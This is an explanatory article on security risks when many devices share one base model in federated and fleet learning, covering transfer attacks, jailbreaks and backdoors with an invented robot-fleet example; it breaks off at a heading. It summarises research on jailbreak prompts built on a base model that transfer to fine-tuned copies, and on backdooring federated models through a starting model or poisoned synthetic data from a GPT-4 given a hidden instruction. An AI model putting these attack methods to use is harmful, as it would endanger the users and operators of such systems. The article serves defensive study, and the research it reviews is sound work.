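# One base model on many devices: the security risks of shared starting weights and leaked random seeds in federated and fleet learning

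## What do the devices share, and who could exploit it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each device trains its own copy of the model and sends back only the result, and a central server merges the results into a new common version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were thinking of phones, because the words people type and the photos they take make good training data, and much of it is private. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) cites Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" classifier as products that used it. Any device or organisation that trains the model locally is called a client. Kairouz and colleagues describe systems with up to ten billion phones or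 sensors, most of which take part only once, and systems with 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks.

The model is usually a neural network. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the thousands or billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input.

The example from here on is an invented fleet of 1,000 delivery robots that a company runs on pavements. Each robot has a camera and a network that labels what is ahead, such as a kerb, dog, pushchair or puddle. The company downloaded a network that somebody else had trained on a large public collection of photographs, then replaced the last layer with a new one, filled with random numbers, for its own labels. The downloaded network is the fleet's base model. The fleet's starting weights are the full set of numbers that every robot begins with, both downloaded and random.

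The robots then keep learning. They could train at night on the day's pictures and send only their changed weights to the company, which is called federated learning. Or the company could collect the pictures and train in its own data centre. Both are forms of fleet learning, in which many deployed machines of one kind improve a common model. The company has to keep training the model because the robots' surroundings change, for example when snow falls or new kinds of scooter appear. Training a deployed model on new data over time is called continual learning.

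Real pipelines look much like this. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) built one for a summer school in Paris. They took a small network pretrained on ImageNet, a public set of labelled photographs, gave it a random last layer, and trained all of it centrally until it recognised ten kinds of sketch with 97.50% accuracy. They then gave it to ten clients, which trained only the last layer. That layer has 12,810 of the network's 970,762 parameters, so the ten copies could differ in at most 1.32% of their weights.

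### One round of federated averaging

The standard recipe, federated averaging or FedAvg, comes from McMahan and colleagues. A round goes like this:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends each of them the current weights, $w$.
2. Client $i$ trains on its own $n_i$ examples, starting from $w$. It takes a small batch, computes the gradient (the direction in which the error on that batch rises fastest), moves the weights a small step the other way, and repeats. After one or more passes over its data it has weights $w_i$.
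3. Client $i$ returns $w_i$ to the server.
4. The server averages what it receives, and clients with more data count for more.

With $n$ as the total number of examples on the clients in that round, the new weights are

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\, w_i \;=\; w + \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,(w_i - w).$$

The difference $w_i - w$ is the client's update. (Some papers subtract the other way round, which only flips the sign.)

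Suppose the network has two weights and two robots take part. The server sends $w = (0.50, -0.20)$. Robot 1 has 300 pictures and returns $(0.70, -0.20)$. Robot 2 has 100 pictures and returns $(0.30, 0.20)$. Robot 1 counts for three quarters and robot 2 for one quarter, so the first weight becomes $0.75 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.60$ and the second $0.75 \times (-0.20) + 0.25 \times 0.20 = -0.10$. The updates are $(0.20, 0)$ and $(-0.20, 0.40)$. Their weighted average is $(0.10, 0.10)$, and adding that to $w$ gives the same new weights.

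Anyone who holds both $w$ and $w_i$ can subtract $w$ from $w_i$ to get the update. This matters for security because the update is the part that depends on the robot's pictures. If the client took a single training step with step size $\eta$, its update is exactly $-\eta$ times the gradient on its private data, so an observer who knows $\eta$ can also compute the gradient. Perifanis and Pavlidis recovered the gradient this way for the last layer of their network. Practical systems tend to take many local steps per round because communication is the bottleneck. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with many local steps than with a method that takes one step per round.

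### Why every client starts from the same weights

Averaging the weights of two networks generally fails, because the same unit can do different jobs in each. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer of a trained network, along with their connections, rearranges the weights but leaves the output unchanged. Averaging the original with the swapped copy turns each of those two units into a blend of two jobs. Networks that start from different random numbers have the same problem, because nothing makes them put the same job in the same place.

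McMahan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They trained two small networks, each for 20 passes over its own 600 examples, and then mixed their weights in varying proportions. When the networks had started from different random weights, the mixtures performed badly. When they had started from the same random weights, the half-and-half average had a significantly lower error on the full training set than either original network. The test covered only one averaging step, outside any federated system, but FedAvg relies on the same effect because every client in a round begins from the same $w$. The robot company therefore can't give each robot its own private random start and go on averaging. It would need another way of combining what the robots learn.

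There is more evidence on whether the common start should be random or pretrained. *Where to Begin?* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on four federated benchmarks, two of images and two of text, with 15 variants of the training algorithm. Pretrained starts gave models up to 40% more accurate and needed fewer rounds. They also reduced the harm from clients holding very different data or doing different amounts of training.

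Chen, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance and Applicability of Pre-Training for Federated Learning*, ran a similar comparison on images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, FedAvg reached 82.7% accuracy from random weights and 90.8% from ImageNet weights. The gap between FedAvg and ordinary training on pooled data shrank from 9.0 points to 2.5. Their test closest to the robots used street scenes from 18 German cities, with one client per city. Starting from pre-trained weights there raised mIoU, the average overlap between the regions a model marks and the true ones, from 41.0 to 67.6.

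The two teams differ on why pretraining helps. Nguyen and colleagues found that clients' updates point in more similar directions from a pretrained start, whereas from a random start they are almost at right angles. Chen and colleagues still saw the clients drift. Local training lowered their accuracy on the common test data with or without pretraining, but pretraining improved the averaging step. Both could be true, since the teams measured different things. Two robots can move their weights in similar directions and each still get worse at scenes it never encounters. *Initialization Matters* (Jhunjhunwala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) offers some theory for two-layer image networks. It divides the network's filters, which detect small patterns, into aligned and misaligned ones at the start of training, and shows that uneven data harms learning only in the misaligned ones. Pretraining typically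 leaves fewer misaligned filters.

The benefit has limits. On chest X-rays, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, Chen and colleagues measured 68.9% from random weights and 69.1% from ImageNet weights. *Initialization Is Critical* (2026), a study of forecasting electricity demand, found that pretraining helps only if it leaves the model at a suitable starting point for the federated stage. All of these results come from simulations on existing datasets, not from physical fleets.

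Still, the incentive is clear, and *FedSQ* (2026) describes starting federated training from a publicly pretrained network as common practice. This is awkward for security, because the cheapest good starting point is also one that every attacker can download. A company could pretrain privately instead. Chen and colleagues pretrained a network only on computer-drawn fractals and still reached 64.9 on the street scenes, against 67.6 with ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the gap was larger, 84.9% against 90.8%. They did this for fields that lack public data and did not study secrecy, but the figures give a rough idea of how much performance a company might lose by using unpublished starting weights.

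### Random seeds, and three ways the starting weights get out

The new last layer in the example came from random numbers. To produce these, computers almost always use a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. A toy generator could multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after division by 16. From the seed 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on, every time and on every machine. Real generators are far better, and cryptographic ones make it infeasible to predict the sequence without the seed, but none of them protects against someone who has the seed.

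One seed often controls several random choices. *Initialization Is Critical* fixes the seed at 42 for the initial weights, the shuffling of the data and the choice of clients in each round. Researchers fix seeds so that others can repeat their experiments. Perifanis and Pavlidis split the same 50,000 sketches into training and test sets twice, with seeds 42 and 123. By rerunning both splits, they found that 3,990 of the 5,000 images in the second evaluation set had been in the first training set. An outsider with the seeds, the code and the public sketches could do the same.

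An attacker can come by a fleet's starting weights in three ways, and they give away different things.

The robots' base model has open weights, so an attacker can download it without breaking in and study it for months before the first robot leaves the factory. The download doesn't include the company's last layer or anything the robots learned later.

*Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) lists bus snooping (reading the signals that pass between a device's components) and the interception of traffic between devices, especially unencrypted traffic, as threats. Either can leak weights and gradients. A leak can be worse than open weights because the attacker may get the current model, including its last layer, while the public file contains only the base model it was trained from. However, the leaked copy will differ slightly from what the devices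 run after the next round of training.

If the company's seed leaks, an attacker who knows the generator and the order in which the program fills the layers can rebuild the random numbers exactly. Both are easy to find out because popular training software is open source. In the example, the seed yields only the new last layer, but the rest of the network is a public download, so the attacker can assemble the complete starting weights even though the company never published them. The seed alone isn't enough to rebuild the weights after the first round, because those also depend on the robots' pictures.

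A seed alone can't regenerate a pretrained model, and for a large one, stealing the file is much easier than recomputing it. Pretraining starts from random weights but changes them over a great many steps. To repeat those steps, an attacker would need the same training data in the same order and the same code with the same settings. Settings easily become inconsistent even within one project. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's, the first notebook resized images by one method and the later notebooks by another. The attacker would also need the same numerical behaviour, including the order of additions, because computers round after each one. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in an order that can vary from run to run, and the tiny differences that result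 can grow over thousands of training steps.

### Four attackers

How much an exposure helps an attacker depends on who the attacker is. The table shows four kinds of attacker that the robot fleet could face.

| Attacker | In the robot fleet | Sees | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A stranger on the street or online | The robots' behaviour or the model's answers; the base model, if its weights are open; weights in transit, if the company doesn't encrypt them | What a robot's camera sees, for example with a sticker on a bollard |
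| Malicious client | Someone who owns or has broken into a robot | That robot's data, and the current weights $w$ in every round it joins | Its own training data and the weights it returns |
| Malicious server | Whoever controls the company's training server | $w$ and each client's update, or only their sum under secure aggregation | The weights it sends out, and how it combines the results |
| Upstream supplier | The base model's publisher, or someone who tampered with the file | The base model and perhaps its training data; nothing of the fleet's own training | The base model, before the fleet exists |

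Papers on federated learning often assume that an outside attacker has very little access. In *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026), for instance, the external attacker can send inputs to a deployed model and read the probabilities it returns, but never sees a parameter. Security researchers call this black-box access; an attacker with white-box access has the weights. If the base model's weights are open, an outsider has white-box access to the base model and black-box access to the robot. How much this combination helps an attacker is an empirical question, and it depends on how far the robots' weights have moved from the base model's.

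A malicious client is in a stronger position because federated averaging can't work without sending $w$ to the clients. The weights of a 1,000-robot fleet are therefore only about as secure as its least protected robot. *Assessing Robustness, Privacy, and Fairness in Federated Learning Integrated with Foundation Models* (Li and Wang, 2024), a position paper, argues that an attacker who compromises one client can also use its model to craft inputs that fool the models on others. Hardware that keeps the weights from a robot's owner would remove the malicious client's advantage unless someone broke the hardware's protection.

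An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages. The malicious server in *No More Guessing* (2026) alters the weights it sends out so that the clients' replies reveal more, and the clients apply those weights without checking them. This server can't add layers to the network or change its connections, and it knows nothing about the clients' data except the range of values each input can take. A client would have trouble noticing the alterations, since unaltered weights also change from round to round.

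The upstream supplier doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of attacker. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, sorts attackers into insiders and outsiders, and attacks into those that need many rounds and those that need only one. A supplier is outside the fleet and acts once, before training begins, but reaches every robot. Li and Wang argue that such an attack also gets past defences that discard unusual updates, because the clients are honest, train on clean data and send back ordinary-looking updates. Their argument rests on how the defences work, and only experiments can show whether the tampering survives the robots' later training. Attackers can also team up, and a supplier who owns a single robot can see both the starting point of training and its current state. For seeds, the company's own engineers matter too, because they chose the number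 and may have left it in a configuration file.

Secure aggregation and differential privacy are two protections that come up often in this field. Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but no single update, because each client hides its own behind random masks that cancel in the total. In the two-robot example, each robot would multiply its update by its number of pictures. The server would see only the sum, $(40, 40)$, and divide by 400 to get the same $(0.10, 0.10)$ as before. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what the system releases, and developers usually enforce it by adding noise. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), from a series by a British government body and the US standards institute NIST, explains that a system may need both because hiding the updates does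 not protect training data that the finished model has memorised, and differential privacy is the most comprehensive remedy for that. Neither protection checks where the starting weights came from, so the robot company could run both correctly and still send all 1,000 robots a base model that somebody had tampered with.

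## Do attacks built on the base model work on its fine-tuned copies?

Laboratory tests suggest that attacks built on the base model often work on its fine-tuned copies. An attacker can download the robots' base model, search for an altered picture that fools it, and then show that picture to a robot in the hope of fooling it too. This is called a transfer attack because the input is crafted against one model and used against another. The attacker prepares the picture on their own computer, so the company sees no stream of odd queries that might warn it. The attack can fail only if fine-tuning, the further training that turned the base model into the robots' model, has changed the model enough.

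### Why fine-tuning leaves weaknesses in place

A toy model detects whether a robot is looking at a kerb. It multiplies three brightness values by three weights, adds the results, and outputs "kerb" if the total is above zero. The base model's weights are (2, −1, 0.5), so for the input (1, 1, 1) the total is 1.5 and the output is "kerb". An attacker who knows the weights lowers each brightness value that has a positive weight by 0.5 and raises the one that has a negative weight by 0.5. The input becomes (0.5, 1.5, 0.5), the total falls to −0.25, and the model no longer outputs "kerb".

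Suppose the company fine-tunes this model and the weights become (1.8, −1.1, 0.7). The attacker has never seen these numbers, but the attack still works, because the copy computes 1.4 on the original input and −0.4 on the altered one. It is also the best possible attack of its size against the copy, because fine-tuning changed the sizes of the weights but not their signs. A separately trained model might have the weights (1.6, 0.9, −1.1). It would also compute 1.4 on the original input, but 1.6 on the altered one, so it would still detect the kerb.

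Real networks have many layers, and each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers. These lists are the network's internal representation of the input. Fine-tuning usually changes this representation little, because it takes a limited number of small steps from the base weights and a new task seldom requires the model to relearn what it already computes about edges or grammar. Some companies leave most of the representation unchanged. Perifanis and Pavlidis's ten clients trained only the last layer of their sketch classifier, so a picture that scrambled the output of the earlier layers would have given all ten last layers the same scrambled input.

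Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, collected prompts that broke the safety training of a base model and recorded the model's internal representation of each. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from these representations which prompts would also break a fine-tuned copy, and tested it on a copy it had not been trained on. For copies of Meta's Llama 2 7B, the predictions were right about 75% of the time or more when the representations came from roughly the 15th layer onwards. This held even when the unseen copy had been fine-tuned on mathematics and none of the others had. Even before fine-tuning, the base model therefore contains much of the information about which attacks will carry over.

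### Image models

The first evidence came from image models. Tan and colleagues credit Yinghua Zhang and colleagues (2020) with showing that images crafted on a pretrained model fool its fine-tuned copies more often than images crafted on other models do. Ban and Dong (2022) then aimed their attack at the early layers, which change least when an image model is fine-tuned.

*As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) shows that one such attack can harm many systems. The team attacked the image encoder of CLIP, a public model that links pictures with text. Many other systems reuse this encoder, which turns a picture into a representation. The team changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps, choosing the changes so that the encoder's representation of every patch pointed away from the original. They didn't need to know how the other systems used that representation.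 The altered pictures reduced the performance of more than 20 systems across four tasks. One system that divides pictures into labelled regions fell from 54.07 to 6.13 mIoU. Systems that answer questions about pictures lost much less, keeping 67% of their normal performance on average. Hu and colleagues suspect that these systems often guess from the wording of the question.

Attacks could work well without using the target's exact encoder. Hu and colleagues built attacks on two CLIP encoders with different designs, ViT-B and ConvNeXt-L. Two of the target systems, ZSSeg and ZegFormer, use ViT-B, yet the ConvNeXt-L attack hurt them more. It lowered ZSSeg to 6.31 mIoU, against 8.26 for the ViT-B attack, and ZegFormer to 7.64, against 9.05. It also did more damage to all five object detectors that the team lists as using ViT-B. Encoders of the same designs that were trained to classify pictures,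 without CLIP's training on text, produced much weaker attacks. The training method that the two CLIP encoders share therefore mattered a lot in these tests.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated these influences more carefully. They trained 60 detectors of faked faces, one for every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. For each detector, they used two attack methods to alter 2,000 fake pictures so that it classified them as real, then tested the altered pictures on the other 59 detectors. The table shows how much higher the success rate was, in percentage points, when two detectors shared a given property, with the other properties held fixed.

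| Source and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Fine-tuning data | 3.19 | 19.03 |

Sharing a kind of pretraining is a weaker connection than sharing a base model, because networks of different designs can't have the same starting weights. Two detectors with the same design and the same pretraining come closest to two copies of one base model, and they have both advantages. Mamede and colleagues trained each detector only once, so chance variation between training runs could explain some of the difference, but the effects are probably too large and consistent for chance to explain them all.

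Average success rates were low, at 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT, but these averages describe an attacker who picks one source model blindly and tries once. The team also counted how often at least one attack from a pool of source models worked on a picture. This happened for 64.48% of pictures, even after the team excluded every source that had the target's design or its full set of fake training pictures. That figure is an upper bound, since the attacker must find out which version works. This is fairly easy with a delivery robot, because anyone can try one sticker after another on a bollard and watch what the robot does.

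Most of these attacks succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) sets a harder goal, which is to make the fine-tuned copy give an answer the attacker chose, when the attacker has only the public encoder and knows nothing about the later task. This matters a lot for the robots, because one that mistakes a pushchair for a dog will probably still stop, but one that mistakes it for a puddle might not.

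### Language models: *One Leak Away*

Tan and colleagues asked the same question about chat models, where the usual attack is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful answers it was trained to refuse. Their attacker has the weights of the public base model and knows that the target is a fine-tuned copy of it, but doesn't know the company's training data or settings and can't query the target before the attack. These limits are stricter than those of the black-box access in the previous section.

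They measure success by the transfer success rate. For $N$ prompts,

$$\text{TSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_{\text{base}}(x_i)\, J_{\text{copy}}(x_i),$$

where $J$ is 1 if a separate judge model finds that the answer to prompt $x_i$ is harmful, and 0 otherwise. A prompt counts only if it breaks both models. If 87 of 100 prompts break the base model and 70 of those also break the copy, the rate is 70%, although four fifths of the prompts that worked on the base model carried over.

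The team fine-tuned each of eight chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, separately on five public datasets, producing 40 copies. Two of the datasets covered general instructions, two covered programming and one covered school mathematics. Without an attack, both the base models and the copies refused nearly all the harmful requests. In the team's method, the attacker first fine-tunes a few practice copies of the base model on unrelated data, learns what distinguishes the attack prompts that also work on those copies, and then favours prompts of that kind. The table gives the average success on the five copies of four of the base models. GCG is an older automated method.

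| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG with the copy's own weights | 47.4% | 34.8% | 43.8% | 65.0% |
| GCG with only the base weights | 24.4% | 12.4% | 17.2% | 24.4% |
| New method with only the base weights | 69.6% | 75.8% | 89.0% | 67.2% |

The two GCG rows show how much private fine-tuning reduces an attack's success when the method stays the same. With only the base weights, GCG kept between about a third and a little over half of its success across all eight base models. The better method more than made up for this loss, reaching 62.6% to 89.0%. None of the three methods that did not use the base model exceeded 25.4%.

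GCG prompts transferred consistently better from a copy's own base model than from an unrelated one. With the stronger method, the advantage usually remained, but prompts from unrelated base models also transferred well, and many mismatched pairs exceeded 60%. Prompts from Llama 2 13B did worst, averaging about 37% on copies of other models. Prompts from Qwen 7B worked better on copies of DeepSeek 7B than on copies of Qwen 7B. A company would therefore gain some protection by keeping its base model's name secret, if the attacker can't work it out, but probably not much against the strongest attacks.

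### Similar models share weaknesses

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) propose in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that models fail on the same prompts when they represent inputs in similar ways, whatever their ancestry. This would explain why prompts from one family of models work on another.

To measure similarity, they gave 10,000 harmless instructions to each of 20 open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each instruction, they recorded the 100 others that each model placed closest to it. The similarity score for two models is the number of neighbours that appear on both lists divided by the number that appear on at least one. With three neighbours instead of 100, if one model places instructions A, B and C closest and the other places B, C and D, the lists share two of four instructions and the score is 0.5.

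Angell and colleagues also ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times on every model. They defined a prompt's strength on a model as its average score for harmful and useful answers, then tested how well strength on one model predicts which prompts break another. It predicted this well for every pair of very similar models. Results varied for dissimilar pairs, some of which also shared many weaknesses. Similarity therefore seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The pattern was more consistent among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

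This is only a correlation, so the team also changed the similarity on purpose. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and also trained it on its own refusals to preserve its safety behaviour. When an Alibaba Qwen model imitated a Google Gemma model, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks built on the imitator worked better on the imitated model after this training. An outsider who can question a model but can't find its base weights could therefore build a stand-in by sending the target only harmless requests.

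Angell and colleagues compared published models and did not test private copies of one base model. A lightly fine-tuned copy should be more similar to its base model than a Qwen model is to a Gemma model, so their result fits Tan and colleagues' findings, but this is an inference.

### What could break the link

An attack that works on a base model won't always work on a fine-tuned copy, and the obvious way to make the copy differ more is to train it harder. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned their copies lightly, with one pass over the data and a small step size, which took about 45 minutes on eight graphics processors for a 7-billion-parameter model. When they varied the step size and the number of passes on Llama 2 7B, transfer stayed about the same. A further round of training on human preferences lowered transfer by 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. Copies that differed from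 the base model only by a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that amounted to about 0.06% of the parameters in Llama 2 7B, were as vulnerable as fully fine-tuned ones. At 70 billion parameters, the team tested only LoRA copies and measured transfer rates of 52% to 64%, so the effect of full fine-tuning at that size is unknown. A robot fleet that learns continually, training every night for three winters, may move much further from its base model than any of these copies did.

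Changing the prompt format had little effect on transfer. When the team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with another template for instructions and answers, the transfer rate went from 69% to 73%. Storing the weights at lower precision, which companies do to fit models onto small devices, did not stop attacks from transferring.

Tan and colleagues tried an input filter that rejects unnatural-looking text, but it stopped none of their prompts because they read like ordinary language. Reminding the model of its safety rules lowered the attack's success rate on copies of Llama 2 7B only from 69.6% to 64.8%. The best existing defence they tested, which retrains the model to disrupt the representations behind harmful answers, lowered it to 54.6%. Angell and colleagues recommend a classifier outside the model, which the company can inspect and update separately. A comparable safeguard for the robots would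 be a distance sensor that stops the wheels regardless of the camera network's output.

Another option is to harden the downloaded model before fine-tuning. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) sets the goal of a single hardened encoder that resists attacks across many later tasks, loses no accuracy on ordinary inputs and needs no outside data.

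Tan and colleagues propose secretly changing the starting weights. Before fine-tuning, the company shuffles the hidden units in some layers and rescales paired weights in others, so that the changes cancel and the model's answers stay the same. The company keeps the shuffles and scales as a secret key. It fine-tunes this disguised model, while the attacker still prepares prompts on the public one. Across the eight base models, the attack success rate fell from 62.6–89.0% to 16.4–33.8%. Accuracy on school mathematics was 29.3% with the defence and 28.3% without it, and the share of syntactically valid code dropped by 3 to 4 percentage points. An attacker who guessed ten random keys for each of three base models, and kept the best result for each, had an average success rate of 29.9%.

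These are good numbers, but it isn't clear why the defence works so well. Before fine-tuning, the disguised model gives exactly the same answers as the public one, so every prompt that breaks one breaks the other. The protection must therefore arise during fine-tuning. Shuffling can't produce it, because standard training changes the shuffled weights just as it would have changed the originals, apart from rounding. That leaves the rescaling, which changes how strongly a given training step affects the model. Applying the shuffling and rescaling separately would test this explanation. Companies would be unwise to rely on the defence until another team repeats the result.

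### From one copy to a whole fleet

The success rates above measure the share of inputs that break one copy. A company with a fleet also needs to know whether its devices fail together. For example, a 30% success rate across 10,000 hypothetical devices could describe at least three very different fleets.

| Fleet | First time the input appears | Second time | Failed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
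| Each device fails at random, independently of the others | About 3,000 fail | About 3,000 fail, of which about 900 also failed before | About 5,100 |
| The input always defeats the same 30% | 3,000 fail | The same 3,000 fail | 3,000 |
| All devices are identical, and 30% of inputs defeat them | All 10,000 fail, or none | Same as the first time | All 10,000, or none |

Each fleet averages 3,000 failures per showing. If the same 3,000 devices fail every time, the attacker can learn which ones they are and rely on them, but the company can also find them with a single test and take them off the street. If all the devices are identical, the attacker only needs to buy one. With ten candidate inputs, each with a 30% chance of working, the probability that at least one defeats the purchased device is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. The attacker can test the inputs at home and use one that works,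 which then defeats all 10,000 devices. In the independent fleet, success on the purchased device would not help the attacker predict whether the input works on the others.

Cross-checks between identical devices are also useless. Suppose each robot misjudges a crossing 30% of the time. Two robots that fail independently would both be wrong 9% of the time, but two running the same weights on the same picture would both be wrong 30% of the time, and adding a third identical robot wouldn't lower that rate.

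Separately fine-tuned copies fall between these extremes. Tan and colleagues could predict failures on one copy from failures on others, so the failures overlap. The prompts they built on each of the five copies of Llama 2 7B also had moderate success on the other four. Measuring the overlap properly would require showing every copy the same inputs and counting how often they fail together.

None of these experiments involved federated training, but a fleet that uses federated averaging should be close to the case where all the models are identical, because the company normally deploys the common weights on every robot. Robots that keep a private last layer or adapter would differ slightly, and the LoRA results suggest that such small differences may not be enough to stop an attack from transferring.

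A malicious client can build its attack on the fleet's current weights, so it doesn't need the base model. Tan and colleagues' secret key doesn't help here, because every client must hold the disguised weights to train them. The team acknowledges that an attacker with those weights could approximate the key.

Even if secure hardware hides the weights from a robot's owner, the owner may still have the robot's pictures. The owner could let the robot take part honestly for months, then use those pictures and the public base model to train a substitute model and develop attacks on it. Defences that look for unusual updates would miss this, because the robot's updates were all normal. Mamede and colleagues' figures suggest the shared data would make the substitute a better source of attacks, by 3 to 19 percentage points depending on the attack. But their detectors shared an entire set of training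 data, and one robot has only about a thousandth of what a fleet of 1,000 has seen, so the gain would probably be smaller.

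## Does a backdoor in the starting model survive federated and continual training?

A backdoor in the starting model can survive both federated and continual training, but ordinary backdoors often fade, and the ones that last tend to be those an attacker designed to last. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the robot fleet's network could label anything with a yellow sticker on it as a puddle. The network would work normally on ordinary pictures, so the company's accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor. Unlike the transfer attacks in the previous section, which exploit weaknesses that nobody planted, a backdoor is a weakness the attacker chooses before the fleet exists.

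### Why outlier detection fails

An attacker who owns one robot can try to train a backdoor into the fleet by putting stickers on some of the robot's own pictures, labelling those pictures "puddle", training on them and sending in the update. Averaging then dilutes the update. Suppose the backdoor requires one weight to move by 1.0, and 100 robots with equal amounts of data take part in the round. If only the attacker's robot moves that weight, the common weight moves by 0.01, and the honest robots may move it back in the next round. The attacker could multiply the update by 100, but it would then be far larger than the others, and many defences for federated learning cap the size of each update or discard updates that differ too much from the rest.

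An upstream supplier avoids both problems. Let $w$ be the clean starting weights and $b$ the supplier's tampering, so that every robot starts from $w + b$. Robot $i$ trains on honest pictures and ends at $w + b + u_i$. Its update is

$$(w + b + u_i) - (w + b) = u_i,$$

and the tampering has cancelled out. The new common weights are $w + b + \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n} u_i$, which still contain all of $b$ except for whatever the honest updates happen to undo. These updates won't be exactly the same as updates from a clean start, because gradients depend on the weights. But every robot starts from the same tampered weights, so no robot stands out. A stricter filter would only discard more honest updates.

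### The first federated test

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared the two routes in *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*. Their attacker tampers with the starting weights indirectly, through synthetic training data that the server requests from GPT-4. The attacker has given GPT-4 a hidden instruction to add a trigger and a wrong label to some of the examples. In the movie reviews (the SST-2 dataset), the trigger was the meaningless token "cf" at the end of a positive review, which GPT-4 labelled as negative. In the news articles (AG-News), the trigger was an irrelevant sentence about a 3D movie, and the wrong label was "World".

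The server trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 10,000 synthetic examples and sent the result to 100 simulated clients. In each of 50 rounds, a random 15% of the clients trained it on clean data. A second version had 10 clients, which all took part in every round. The table shows how many of the triggered texts received the attacker's label at the end of training, for runs in which the clients' data were evenly mixed.

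| Test | No attack | One malicious client | Backdoored starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 100 clients | 22.29% | 65.76% | 99.77% |
| AG-News, 100 clients | 1.15% | 7.53% | 93.76% |
| SST-2, 10 clients | 42.11% | 100.00% | 99.77% |
| AG-News, 10 clients | 0.73% | 98.92% | 95.57% |

Accuracy on clean text stayed within one percentage point of its level without an attack. AG-News is the more convincing test, because in the 10-client SST-2 run the model labelled 42% of triggered reviews negative even without an attack, although it got only about 9% of ordinary reviews wrong. The unusual trigger token alone apparently pushes an untampered model towards "negative", so some of the reviews would have flipped without a backdoor.

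With 10 clients, the ordinary attack worked as well as the backdoored starting model, because the malicious client took part in every round and supplied about a tenth of the average. The supplier's advantage is therefore largest in fleets of phones or robots and smallest in a group of ten hospitals, though even there the supplier does not have to join the training.

The attack was weaker on images. Li and colleagues used a tennis ball as the trigger to make the model label dogs as cats in CIFAR-10 pictures. The attack worked on 74.43% of triggered pictures with evenly mixed data and 78.59% with uneven data. They suspect it was weaker because it had only one source class, dogs. They claim that the attack evades existing defences, but they infer this from the absence of unusual updates and did not test any defences.

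### What happened when defences were running

In *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, Li, Wu and Wang (2024) tested seven defences, but with a changed set-up in which the server keeps the poisoned synthetic data and reuses it in every round. After averaging the clients' weights, the server trains the common model on this data to reproduce the clients' combined answers, a step called distillation. This inadvertently renews the backdoor 50 times.

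The table shows results on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten clients and CIFAR-100 with five. Success is the share of triggered pictures that the model gave the attacker's label, and cost is the accuracy lost on clean pictures, in percentage points.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, even data: success | Cost | CIFAR-100, uneven data: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.83% | – | 83.37% | – |
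| Cap on update size | 72.42% | 3.14 | 45.51% | 3.75 |
| Cap plus random noise | 80.24% | 15.28 | 43.74% | 3.99 |
| Krum, which keeps only the most typical update | 93.36% | 1.72 | 79.17% | 12.74 |
| Pruning after training | 84.79% | 0.56 | 64.85% | 1.89 |

Three other filters, ClipCluster, SignGuard and RFOUT, left attack success rates between 79.99% and 92.84% in the same two tests. So the prediction that filters on updates would fail was mostly right, although capping helped more than predicted. Giving clients different final layers didn't help either, and the attack still worked 93.77% of the time on evenly mixed CIFAR-10.

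However, the server kept renewing the backdoor, so these numbers don't show that a backdoor in the starting weights lasts. Li, Wu and Wang also tested it without renewal. With ten clients and evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data, they poisoned only the data that trained the starting model and used clean data for distillation. The attack's success rate gradually fell to about 10%. With a clean starting model and poisoned distillation data, the attack took 40 rounds to reach 80%.

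This seems to conflict with the 2023 result, in which text backdoors survived 50 rounds without being renewed. The most likely explanation is that the 2023 models received less clean training. The 2023 image backdoor survived at 74% in a setting where an untampered model reached only 69% accuracy. In the setting where the backdoor faded, an untampered model reached 82%, so clients had trained it considerably more. The triggers also differed, so this explanation is only an inference. If it is correct, a fleet that trains for years should lose an ordinary backdoor in its starting weights unless something puts it back.

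### Why clean training can leave a backdoor alone

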